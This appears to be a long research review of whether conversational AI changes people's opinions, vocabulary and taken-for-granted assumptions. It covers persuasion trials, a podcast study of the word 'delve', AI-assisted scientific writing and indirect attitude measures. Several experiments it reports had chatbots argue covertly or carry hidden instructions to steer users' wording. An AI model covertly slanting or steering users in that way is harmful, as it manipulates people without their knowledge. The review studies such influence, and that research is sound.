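*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that only 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 80% of it remained from one week to the next. If the covert chatbot's effect faded at the same rate, the chatbot must have added about 0.008 SD a week to reach 0.034 SD in eight weeks, and the total would level off at about 0.04 SD, however long people used it. If none of the effect faded, it would reach about 0.22 SD in a year. Covert influence might fade more slowly than the effect of an argument people remember having, but nobody has shown that it does.

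The trial doesn't show whether people's assumptions changed. Its reported outcome is their attitude to a policy, which could stay the same whether or not their assumptions shifted. The chatbot also argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions rather than pushing everyone the same way.

The trial also has a version of television research's saturation problem. Its comparison group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, so any assumptions that ordinary chatbots share would have reached all three groups. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a hidden slant to a chatbot. Measuring the drift caused by an ordinary chatbot would require a comparison group that didn't use one at all.

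### When the chatbot argues openly

Chatbots used to persuade people are good at it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared four models with a short video of a human advocate, and asked participants whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, close to the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week trial. Typically, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. The researchers measured support immediately after the conversation, when effects are largest.

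Even skilled people are less persuasive than chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with human experts, including world championship debaters, in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive, apparently because it could produce more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. In a separate test, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

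*Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether warning people that a chatbot would try to persuade them helped them resist it, using conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Belief among the warned participants still fell by 9.1 points (0.46 SD), and the warning had no detectable effect on the drop. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterargument did make the drop smaller.

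Opinions seem to move when a chatbot supplies facts and reasons, whether or not people expect it to try to persuade them. Presuppositions and missing options supply no reasons, which would explain why ordinary chatbot use has so little effect on opinions. This small effect is compatible with a silent shift in what people take for granted, but also with presuppositions and missing options having no effect at all.

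Open persuasion is also harder outside the laboratory. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon points out that the best evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This is a strong reason to doubt that chatbots will soon transform elections, but it doesn't apply to the daughter, who already wants to read the reply and gets its assumptions along with the advice.

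Polls that record only which side people are on can also miss some effects of open persuasion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI that was told either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but did not raise it. This moves people away from doxa, however, because someone who becomes less sure of a view is more aware that it could be wrong.

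### Acting without a change of mind

Doxa includes what people do as well as what they believe, so an experiment that finds no change in opinion might have missed a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. People who heard the case for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

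The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

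The correlations are very imprecise because there were so few versions of the AI to compare. The first could plausibly be anything from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second from −0.6 to 0.8. Because they compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, they also do not show that the people who signed had kept their old opinions.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI therefore changed what existing supporters did without changing their stated opinions, and an opinion poll would have found them just as much in favour as before. But the AI asked for the signature openly and got it within minutes. The supporters knew what they were doing and could have explained why, which people acting on doxa usually can't.

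Changed beliefs do not always affect what people say in public. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed belief substantially, but only those against the theory made much difference to the mock social media posts participants wrote. People who had become more inclined to believe the theory may have been reluctant to say so. If that happened outside the experiment, private beliefs could change while the posts others use to judge public opinion stayed much the same.

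### How few experiments measured an assumption

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides the clearest evidence that repeated exposure to AI can change a judgement nobody is arguing about. Participants looked at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was more sad or more happy. Working alone, they soon lost a slight initial bias. They then did the task 300 more times, and after each answer they saw the answer of a biased algorithm. When the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their own judgements also became more biased.

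Judging the mood of a crowd at a glance is somewhat like guessing how common something is in society, because people do both without weighing arguments. This experiment suggests that a consistent source can bias judgments of a crowd's mood. But the algorithm gave a verdict on every trial, on a question people had just answered, and they had no life experience to check it against. A chatbot that mentions care homes now and then would influence people much less.

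The table lists the main experiments in order of how openly the AI tried to influence people. The faces experiment is last because its algorithm only gave verdicts.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What researchers measured | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Summarized history | Views on strikes and curricula | Stated opinion |
| Gorodnichenko and Heil | Gave advice | Spending, narratives about inflation | Behaviour, and something close to an assumption |
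| Agarwal and colleagues | Suggested words | Style, and examples chosen | Writing, and something close to a default |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested words with a hidden slant | Posts, and views on social media | Writing and stated opinion |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly, or once openly | Attitude to an economic policy | Stated opinion |
| Chen and colleagues | Argued openly | Support for two policies | Stated opinion |
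| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked openly for a signature | Support for petitions, and signatures | Stated opinion and behaviour |
| *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* | Gave biased verdicts | Judgements of faces | Something close to a prevalence estimate |

Only three of the eight come close to measuring a background assumption, and each has a serious limitation. One involved only five minutes of conversation, another recorded people's examples while the suggestions were still on the screen, and the third did not use a chatbot. None of the results in the table concerns what people think others do or approve of. The experiment on personal values described earlier, and one on spoken vocabulary, add a little evidence about salience and word use. This is very little evidence compared with the research on stated opinions, which has questioned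 tens of thousands of people.

The gap exists because most of these researchers worried about elections and misinformation, for which opinions are the right thing to measure. Small changes to their designs could help fill it. A participant who has just said whether she supports a policy could also estimate how many people in her country support it, or name the first example that comes to mind. In the eight-week trial, those two questions could have shown whether the covert chatbot had changed anything besides the attitude it was arguing against.

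## Has any change in a population been traced to chatbots?

Most experiments with chatbots follow people for minutes or weeks. A change in what a society takes for granted would have to appear across a population over years of ordinary use. The most thorough search for such a change concerns spoken words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people had begun to say words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The 2026 version is larger and covers podcasts up to April 2026.

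The researchers studied speech because people can paste ChatGPT's sentences into an email without adopting its vocabulary, which they can't do in an unscripted conversation.

### Finding the words and the conversations

The researchers first needed a list of words that ChatGPT favours. They took scientific abstracts from before its release, asked GPT models to polish, improve or clarify them, and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. The comparison uses odds, the share of documents with a word divided by the share without it. A word's GPT score is roughly

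ln(odds after editing) − ln(odds before editing),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds become 11 times as high, and its score is ln 11, or 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing multiplied its odds more than fiftyfold. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored highly.

The researchers then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017. Software picked out 931,450 in which at least two people took turns speaking. Because hosts can read from a script, three assistants rated 399 episodes by listening for "um", repetitions and self-corrections, which are rare when people read aloud. A classifier trained on these ratings was right about 90% of the time. Removing the episodes it classified as scripted left 824,634, or 737,083 hours of talk. A language model also removed irrelevant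 matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift from the count for "swift".

### What would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT?

Words go in and out of fashion, so a rise in "delve" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 could be a coincidence. To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases that matched the affected case before the change. A well-known study used this method to compare California, after it adopted a tobacco control programme, with a mix of other American states.

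In the podcast study, the cases are words. For each favoured word, the researchers looked for "donors", words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the favoured word, because if people say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" becomes less common, and comparing the two would exaggerate the change. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path to the favoured word's over the previous six years. An algorithm then weighted these words so that their combined use matched the favoured word's as closely as possible over that period. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to 1.

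For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). Most of these words are unrelated in meaning to "delve", but the weighted mix only has to match the rise and fall in its use before ChatGPT existed.

Suppose a simpler mix has three donors with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In some month after the release, they appear in 2%, 3% and 1% of episodes. The counterfactual for "delve" is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.1%. If people say "delve" in 3% of episodes, its use is 43% above the counterfactual. The researchers applied the same idea to logarithms of these shares, so their arithmetic was different.

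The method goes wrong if something else changes how often people use the donor words. "Dose" is a worrying choice because talk of vaccines dropped sharply after the pandemic. If "dose" dropped with it, the counterfactual would be too low and the gap too large. But the researchers also spread the weight across all 100 donors according to how well each one matched, which limited the effect of any single word, and "delve" still stood out.

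### Placebo tests and results

To see how large a gap chance would produce, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT favoured that word. They measured the mismatch between each word and its synthetic control before and after the release. The mismatch grew more for "delve" than for any donor word, which would happen by chance about once in 101 times.

They also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out on each one. Use of the most favoured words did not accelerate unusually after any of these dates. It accelerated only when the period under study included the real release.

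The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its counterfactual, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |
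| Sample from all categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise was largest among people who had probably encountered the most AI-written text, as one would expect if ChatGPT caused it. Chance could explain the 9% rise in the sample from all categories, so the evidence for a rise comes from particular communities of speakers, not a whole society. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) has a similar limit. It describes a search for 34 AI-related words in popular American podcasts on science and technology, whose speakers seemed likely to have encountered AI-written text.

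Other words rose besides "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose relative to their counterfactuals in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. Eight fell, two of them clearly. The average change was modest, with use growing about 7% a year faster than the counterfactual, or about 11% over 18 months. The researchers also report that the typical word peaked about 50% above its counterfactual, but that figure reflects only each word's highest point.

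Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. People seem to pick up words they often encounter more readily than they drop words they stop encountering. If the same is true of options, a chatbot that never mentions the spare room may have little effect on whether a daughter thinks of it.

### Did the speakers learn these words from chatbots?

The podcast data do not show which speakers had used ChatGPT. A speaker might have picked up "delve" from an article that ChatGPT had edited, or from a colleague. That would still be an indirect influence of ChatGPT.

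Scripts are a bigger problem. The classifier judged each episode by 12.5 minutes from the middle, but the average episode lasted about 54 minutes, and a single "delve" anywhere seems to have been enough to count. A host who read out an introduction drafted by ChatGPT ("today we delve into...") and then spoke unscripted would have added to the total without adopting the word. Such introductions could account for part of the rise.

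Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to test whether a conversation with a chatbot can change what people say. In a guessing game, 496 people chatted with GPT-4o to work out which of six pictures it was describing, then described that picture aloud. The chatbot had secret instructions to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". The researchers chose each word at random, so the results can't be explained by some words being more common than others.

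During the game, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and its synonym 17% of the time. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. When they described new pictures with no chatbot present, they still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the synonym 23% of the time. Asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

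This is good evidence that people can adopt a chatbot's words without noticing. But the delay was only three minutes, and participants were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them a reason to keep its vocabulary. The smaller effect in the direct choice may be a better guide to what they would say outside the experiment.

The words were also near-synonyms, so switching between them didn't change what people took for granted. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" has not learned a new distinction, though the daughter who starts saying "respite care" may have. The experiment shows that users can pick up a term from a chatbot, but not that they learn a new distinction with it.

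### Why did "delve" fall again?

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then declined. OpenAI gave free users a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. At about the same time, the public was learning to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing.

The new model could explain the decline if people say a word only while they keep coming across it. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced them to 0.7 times the human level. As newer models used the word less, users would have come across it less often and gone back to their old habits.

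That explains a return to the counterfactual better than a fall far below it. People still read and hear plenty of English that no model has edited, so GPT-5's slight avoidance of "delve" could hardly reduce the word's use in speech by 35%. People deliberately avoiding the word could, and that would also explain why its use fell in the sample from all categories, where it had never clearly risen. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, mention a similar decline in scientific abstracts after "delve" became known as a ChatGPT word. Other researchers think the scientists who wrote those abstracts had changed how they selected and edited the model's text.

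The fall below the counterfactual is uncertain, however. In science and technology podcasts, where the rise was clearest, the later figure of −15% could be due to chance. The counterfactual is also less reliable by 2026, because it is based on a mix of words that matched "delve" until 2022.

If "delve" declined because the models changed, an assumption that nobody notices would also fade once chatbots stopped repeating it. Lasting drift would require successive and competing models to keep making the same assumption. If the word declined because people recognized it, its decline gives little reason to expect an unnoticed assumption to fade. Anyone can search for a rare word like "delve" and avoid it, but "when you choose a care provider" looks like ordinary advice.

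Some evidence favours the explanation that people avoid words they recognise as typical of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained above their counterfactuals, although GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier models overused. If the other words had declined only because speech follows the models, these three should have declined too. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people which words they associate with AI and checking whether those are the words that fell.

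### How much text does AI help to write?

AI can influence people who never use a chatbot if enough of what they read was written or edited with one. The newest estimate for science comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), which examined 1.2 million open-access papers. By December 2025, 89% of papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI assistance.

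Their method also relies on a counterfactual. They extended the trend in each word's use from 2018 to 2022 and compared it with what happened next. On that trend, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50% did. The 17-point excess understates the use of AI, because an abstract that would have contained "these" anyway cannot add to it. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the expected share, the share of texts with AI assistance is at least

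(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

which here is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. By counting texts that contain any of a large set of such words, the researchers brought this minimum close to the true figure. Earlier studies that reported only the excess found much less. One of them put the minimum at 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, for which the new method gives 31%.

Using AI to edit any section of a paper can leave such words behind, so the 89% does not mean that AI wrote nine papers in ten. The figure varies between countries, from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea for 2025 as a whole. Before ChatGPT, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of these words than other papers, but by 2025 they contained nearly as many.

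Estimates depend on the method as well as the field. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports that a conservative classifier flagged 18.8% of abstracts in 2025, up from 11.9% the year before.

The podcast study complicates all such estimates. Word counts will mistake some unaided writing for AI-assisted writing if scientists have started to use ChatGPT's words on their own, and will miss some assisted writing if scientists avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but think direct editing has a larger and faster effect.

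In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) looked for AI-written text in peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's work. They trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations of them. The share of reviews it classified as AI-generated for the machine learning conference ICLR rose from none in 2023 to 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The imitations all came from one model, so the detector may miss text from others.

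The newest figures come from another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, where Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned language models. The second allowed reviewers to use them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. A detector rated 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. That is well below the 48% of reviews under the ban that the detector did not rate as human-written, so either many reviewers did not admit to using one or the detector misjudged some human writing.

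The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores differed by 0.01. Many reviewers broke the rules, which made the groups more alike than the researchers intended. Still, the wording of the reviews changed noticeably without a similar change in judgements, so changes in wording are weak evidence that writers have come to think differently.

Press releases reach a wider public. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that AI had helped to write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, and up to 24% in corporate ones. The change seems to have come later in the US Congress. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the share of congressional press releases containing an em-dash, which many people associate with AI, rose only from 12.9% in 2021 to 14.7% in 2024, then jumped to 24.8% in 2025. The study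 describes this result as exploratory because it failed one of the checks its plan required. An em-dash also cannot show that AI wrote a particular release. Still, the delay is a reason not to assume that every effect of chatbots should begin in November 2022.

### From words to concepts

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects of AI on language on a ladder of four rungs. Changes on higher rungs matter more for what people mean and infer, but are harder to detect. The last column of the table lists findings that would count against AI having caused a change on each rung.

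| Rung | In the daughter's case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | She says "respite care" | Words follow their earlier trends, or change just as much where few people use AI |
| Phrasing and genre | Her message to her brother follows the same template as other people's | Texts become alike only where AI helped to write them |
| Framing and argument | She treats her father's future as a question of safety | The frame fades after the conversation and is absent from later unaided writing |
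| Concepts and inferences | "Care" means a service, so looking after him herself needs explaining | People draw the same distinctions as before, even if they use new words |

They also distinguish a common expression from a norm. An expression becomes a norm when people correct departures from it, expect it of each other, or write it into forms and templates. Suppose a council used a chatbot to draft its assessment form, and the form asked which care provider the family had chosen. Every family that filled it in would have to work with the assumption that they had chosen one, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot.

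Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that comparisons with a counterfactual can miss some of AI's influence. If chatbots repeat what people would have said anyway, the comparison shows no change, even though AI now helps keep those expressions in use. A chatbot that favours existing arrangements could have this effect. To detect it, researchers would need to know where the text came from.

The ladder is also an incomplete guide to what a society takes for granted, because it covers language but not beliefs about other people. People in a country could double their estimate of how many families pay for care without changing their vocabulary or arguments.

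The podcast study is fairly strong evidence for the first rung because it concerns speech, and use of the words rose most where people probably had the most contact with AI. Evidence for the second rung comes mainly from texts that AI may have helped write, such as the scientific papers and press releases, so it does not show that people write differently on their own.

### Do arguments and concepts change too?

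Language models offer a narrower range of arguments than people do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same public debates. In debates from the *New York Times*, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of models'. If many people published model-written essays, readers would encounter fewer distinct arguments, but the study does not show that anyone's own arguments have changed.

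Two studies of the discussion site Reddit looked for changes among users. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) scored millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum by how closely their phrases matched those of liberal or conservative members of Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while hostility declined. The researchers attribute the widening gap to AI-assisted comments that echo the post they reply to. The gap widened mostly among less active users, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI assistance.

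That would be a large change in a population, but it would not be silent drift. The score measures the political side a comment takes, which is close to a stated opinion, and the two camps moved apart rather than in the same direction. If AI wrote many of the comments, the commenters' views may have changed less than their comments did.

In the second Reddit study, published in August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives in two political forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), because the original measure of similarity rose and fell with comment length. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which made similarity appear to change suddenly.

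Liu repeated the analysis on all 6 million comments, comparing only comments of similar length. The shift among conservatives dropped from 0.96 SD to 0.13 SD, with a plausible range from −0.21 to 0.48, and the two camps showed no reliable difference. Left and right did draw closer together between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Liu's result does not refute Wang and colleagues, who measured political slant in a different forum. But they also found that comments from less active users grew longer, so it matters whether their slant score is sensitive to length. The search for narrowing among WildChat users, described earlier, was also inconclusive.

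Liapis and Panagopoulos list no evidence for the top rung. The nearest candidate is *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), which traced changes in the contexts where words typically appeared in 37,760 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2024. "Ensure" became more specialized and now often means guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a data set. "Utilize" became more general. It often meant using something to its full potential in earlier papers, but more often just meant "use" in later ones.

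These are changes in how a field uses words, but probably not in what its members take for granted. The field's topics changed over the same years, and the shifts in usage were small. For example, 60% of the sentences in an older-style group using "utilize" came from the earlier period, compared with 44% in a newer-style group. If a chatbot replaces "use" with "utilize" in thousands of drafts, the average meaning of "utilize" will change even if no author thinks about it differently. Researchers could run a better test with unscripted podcasts, by checking whether the contexts of a word such as "care" have changed in speech as well.

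## Which measures catch what opinion questions miss?

Nobody asked the podcast speakers about "delve", so no question could influence how often they said it. Research on what people take for granted rarely has that advantage, because asking about an assumption can turn it into an opinion. Asking the daughter how many families pay for care, what her neighbours think of it, or what the country's most important problem is also directs her attention, though less forcefully.

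Researchers use indirect measures to try to detect assumptions that opinion questions miss. They ask about something closely related to the assumption, time responses that people give too quickly to deliberate over, or study what people have said and written for other reasons.

### The first thing people mention

Respondents to an open-ended question have to supply their own options, and the first one they mention is good evidence of their default. An interviewer could ask, "A man of 81 lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. What will his family probably do?" The question does not mention paid care, a spare room or whose job it is to help.

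Word association is quicker. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 3,242 Americans typed up to five words or short phrases they associated with "artificial intelligence". Each answer went in a separate box, which the researchers timed. The order and timing give some idea of how readily each thought came to mind. Researchers could do the same with "looking after an elderly parent" every few years and count how often "care home" came first.

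Somebody then has to sort the answers. For Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, researchers asked 11,114 people what they would like politicians to know about their own situation. Two people independently sorted 300 answers into categories such as "relevant" and "gibberish", with a coefficient of agreement of 0.85. GPT-4o, which matched the human codes on 89% of a larger test set, then sorted the rest. That is good enough for spotting gibberish, but a model that treats paid care as the obvious choice may miss the same assumption in an answer, as may human coders who share it. It is safer to have coders record plain facts, such as who does the caring and who pays, than to ask them to spot assumptions.

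Open-ended questions come closest to measuring defaults, but they don't show how firmly people hold them. A woman asked what a family will do when an elderly relative needs care may say "they'll look at care homes", then think of the spare room a second later. Interviewers can check for this by asking what else the family could do.

### What counts as normal

In the pension example, people's idea of a normal age to stop working changed while their opinions stayed the same. In *Normality* (2017), the psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied what people mean by "normal". They randomly divided 92 Americans into three groups and asked about 20 subjects, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and the third said what was normal. They put the average at 4.0 hours of television, the ideal at 2.3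 and the normal amount at 3.0. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 subjects, and across all 20 the average influenced it about twice as much as the ideal did.

People who think the ideal amount is low might also have different ideas about the average, so Bear and Knobe ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool. They showed people 100 pictures of the tool at different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. They randomly varied which lengths were common and which earned the best grades. When people then adjusted a picture to show a "normal" tool, both the common lengths and the well-graded ones influenced the length they chose. People who were asked for an "average" tool did not move towards the well-graded lengths.

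A chatbot could make paid care seem more normal by making it seem more common or better. A researcher who asks only how normal it seems can't tell which has happened, and also needs to ask how common and how good people think it is.

Bear and Knobe also tried a less direct version. They told people that someone watched a randomly chosen number of hours of television and asked whether that was a small or a large amount. The answers switched from small to large at 3.8 hours. An interviewer could similarly say that a man stopped working at 64, 66 or 68 and ask whether that was early or late. The answers would show what people take to be the proper age to retire, without anyone having to say that there is one. However, the method is less sensitive to ideals. The switching point for television was much closer to the average than to the "normal" figure.

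### How fast people sort words

The Implicit Association Test measures associations by speed. In the version about body weight, people press one key for thin figures and pleasant words and another for fat figures and unpleasant words. The pairings then switch. If people are slower after the switch, the test's designers infer that they associate thinness with good things. The score is roughly

(average time with the less familiar pairing − average time with the familiar one) / SD of the response times.

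Someone who responds in an average of 900 milliseconds with one pairing and 800 with the other, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4. A version for the daughter's case could pair "nurse" and "agency", or "daughter" and "spare room", with words such as "usual" and "odd". She would soon guess what the test was about, but could not easily control how fast she responded.

Millions of volunteers have taken these tests on the Project Implicit website, where they also state their preferences. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) analysed 9.5 million American results from 2007 to 2024 in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*. Stated preferences and response times often changed at different rates. The stated preference for young people over old people fell by 33%, while the response-time score hardly moved. On sexuality, the stated preference fell by 86% and the response-time score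 by 61%. The age result is the opposite of a shift in assumptions that leaves stated opinions unchanged, because stated opinions changed and the associations measured by response times apparently did not.

The change after 2020 was closer to silent drift. The long decline in bias stopped or reversed on every topic with earlier data. For race, skin tone, disability and body weight, response-time scores began to rise around the middle of 2020, and stated preferences followed about a year later. If this timing is right, opinion questions missed the change for about a year.

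The turning points call for caution because Charlesworth and colleagues describe their search for them as exploratory, and the rises in response-time scores from 2021 to 2024 were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 SD. Scores on unrelated topics turned within a few months of each other, which could reflect a broad social change or a change in who took the tests or how they took them during the pandemic. The researchers weighted the sample to keep its makeup constant, and found the same trends among first-time participants and among people sent by a school or employer. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 triggered rapid but fleeting decline* describes a brief fall in response-time racial bias that year, with no similar fall in stated bias. Such a dip and recovery could make a turning point look more dramatic than it was.

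Researchers have argued for decades about what the Implicit Association Test measures. Critics point out that a person's score can change a lot between sittings and that it predicts behaviour poorly. Some think the test shows which pairings a person has often encountered, regardless of what that person believes. In the Project Implicit data, the correlation between scores and stated preferences ranges from 0.12 for age to 0.45 for sexuality. Charlesworth and colleagues reply that the test works better for populations than for individuals, and that scores reflect the surrounding culture.

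If the critics are right about familiarity, the test measures prejudice poorly but could be useful for measuring what a culture repeats. What a culture repeats is still not doxa, because someone can know that people associate old age with care homes and find the association absurd.

### Associations in a century of text

Researchers can't give a response-time test to people who lived in 1920, but they can study what those people wrote. A word embedding represents each word as a long list of numbers, which a program adjusts until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Researchers then compare words by the angle between their lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An association score for "care" could be

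similarity to words for services − similarity to words for family.

If "care" scored 0.35 − 0.42 = −0.07 in text from 1990 and 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08 in text from 2020, its typical context would have moved from the family towards services.

Garg and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to American text from across the twentieth century in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They measured whether occupations were closer to words for women or words for men, and compared the results with census figures. Occupations with more women tended to be closer to words for women, and these associations changed over the decades along with women's share of the jobs. The adjectives closest to Asian names also changed, from words like "barbaric" early in the century to words like "passive" near its end.

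This method avoids the paradox because the writers were not answering a researcher's question. But as the census comparison suggests, "nurse" may be close to "she" because most nurses were women. The text would then reflect a fact that writers knew, without showing that they thought it natural. Writers also have little reason to mention what every reader assumes. The people who published books in 1920 were not typical of their society, and a change in the mix of novels, newspapers and manuals can look like a change in associations.

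### How opinions hang together

Bourdieu observed that two people can give the same answer on different grounds. Researchers can look for those grounds in how each person's answers relate to one another. For example, they could ask 100 people whether paid care is second-best and whether a daughter should work fewer hours to look after a parent.

| | Agree with both | Agree only with the first | Agree only with the second | Agree with neither | Correlation |
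|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Ten years later | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In both surveys, 50% agree with each statement, so a pollster would report no change. But in the first survey, people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the other, perhaps because they see both as part of a family's duty. Ten years later, knowing someone's answer to one doesn't help predict their answer to the other.

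In *Mapping Shared Understandings Using Relational Class Analysis* (2011), the sociologist Amir Goldberg developed a method that groups people by the pattern of their answers. Two people who disagree about everything can belong to the same group if they divide the subject along the same lines. For example, one may love opera and hate country music while the other feels the reverse, but both treat the two genres as opposites. Goldberg applied the method to Americans' musical tastes and found groups that organized their tastes on different principles.

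In *Belief Network Analysis*, Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey (2017) treated beliefs as points in a network and the correlations between them as links. They found people's identification as liberal or conservative at the centre. If a different belief became central, that would suggest people had begun to organize their views differently, even if support for each policy stayed the same.

These methods need no new questions, so researchers can apply them to decades of old surveys. But they can't detect an assumption that everyone shares. If every respondent took it for granted that families pay for care, their answers would not vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. Careless answers also weaken correlations, so opinions may appear to have become less closely related when the survey has only become less reliable.

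### When AI gets into the evidence

Text published since 2022 is a worse guide to people's associations than older text because AI has helped write so much of it, including parts of most new biomedical papers. An embedding trained on such text mixes the writers' associations with the model's. If "care" moved towards services in that text, the writers' assumptions might not have changed. The text would still matter as a source of spillover, since people read it. To learn about the writers, researchers need unscripted speech or text that they know people wrote without AI.

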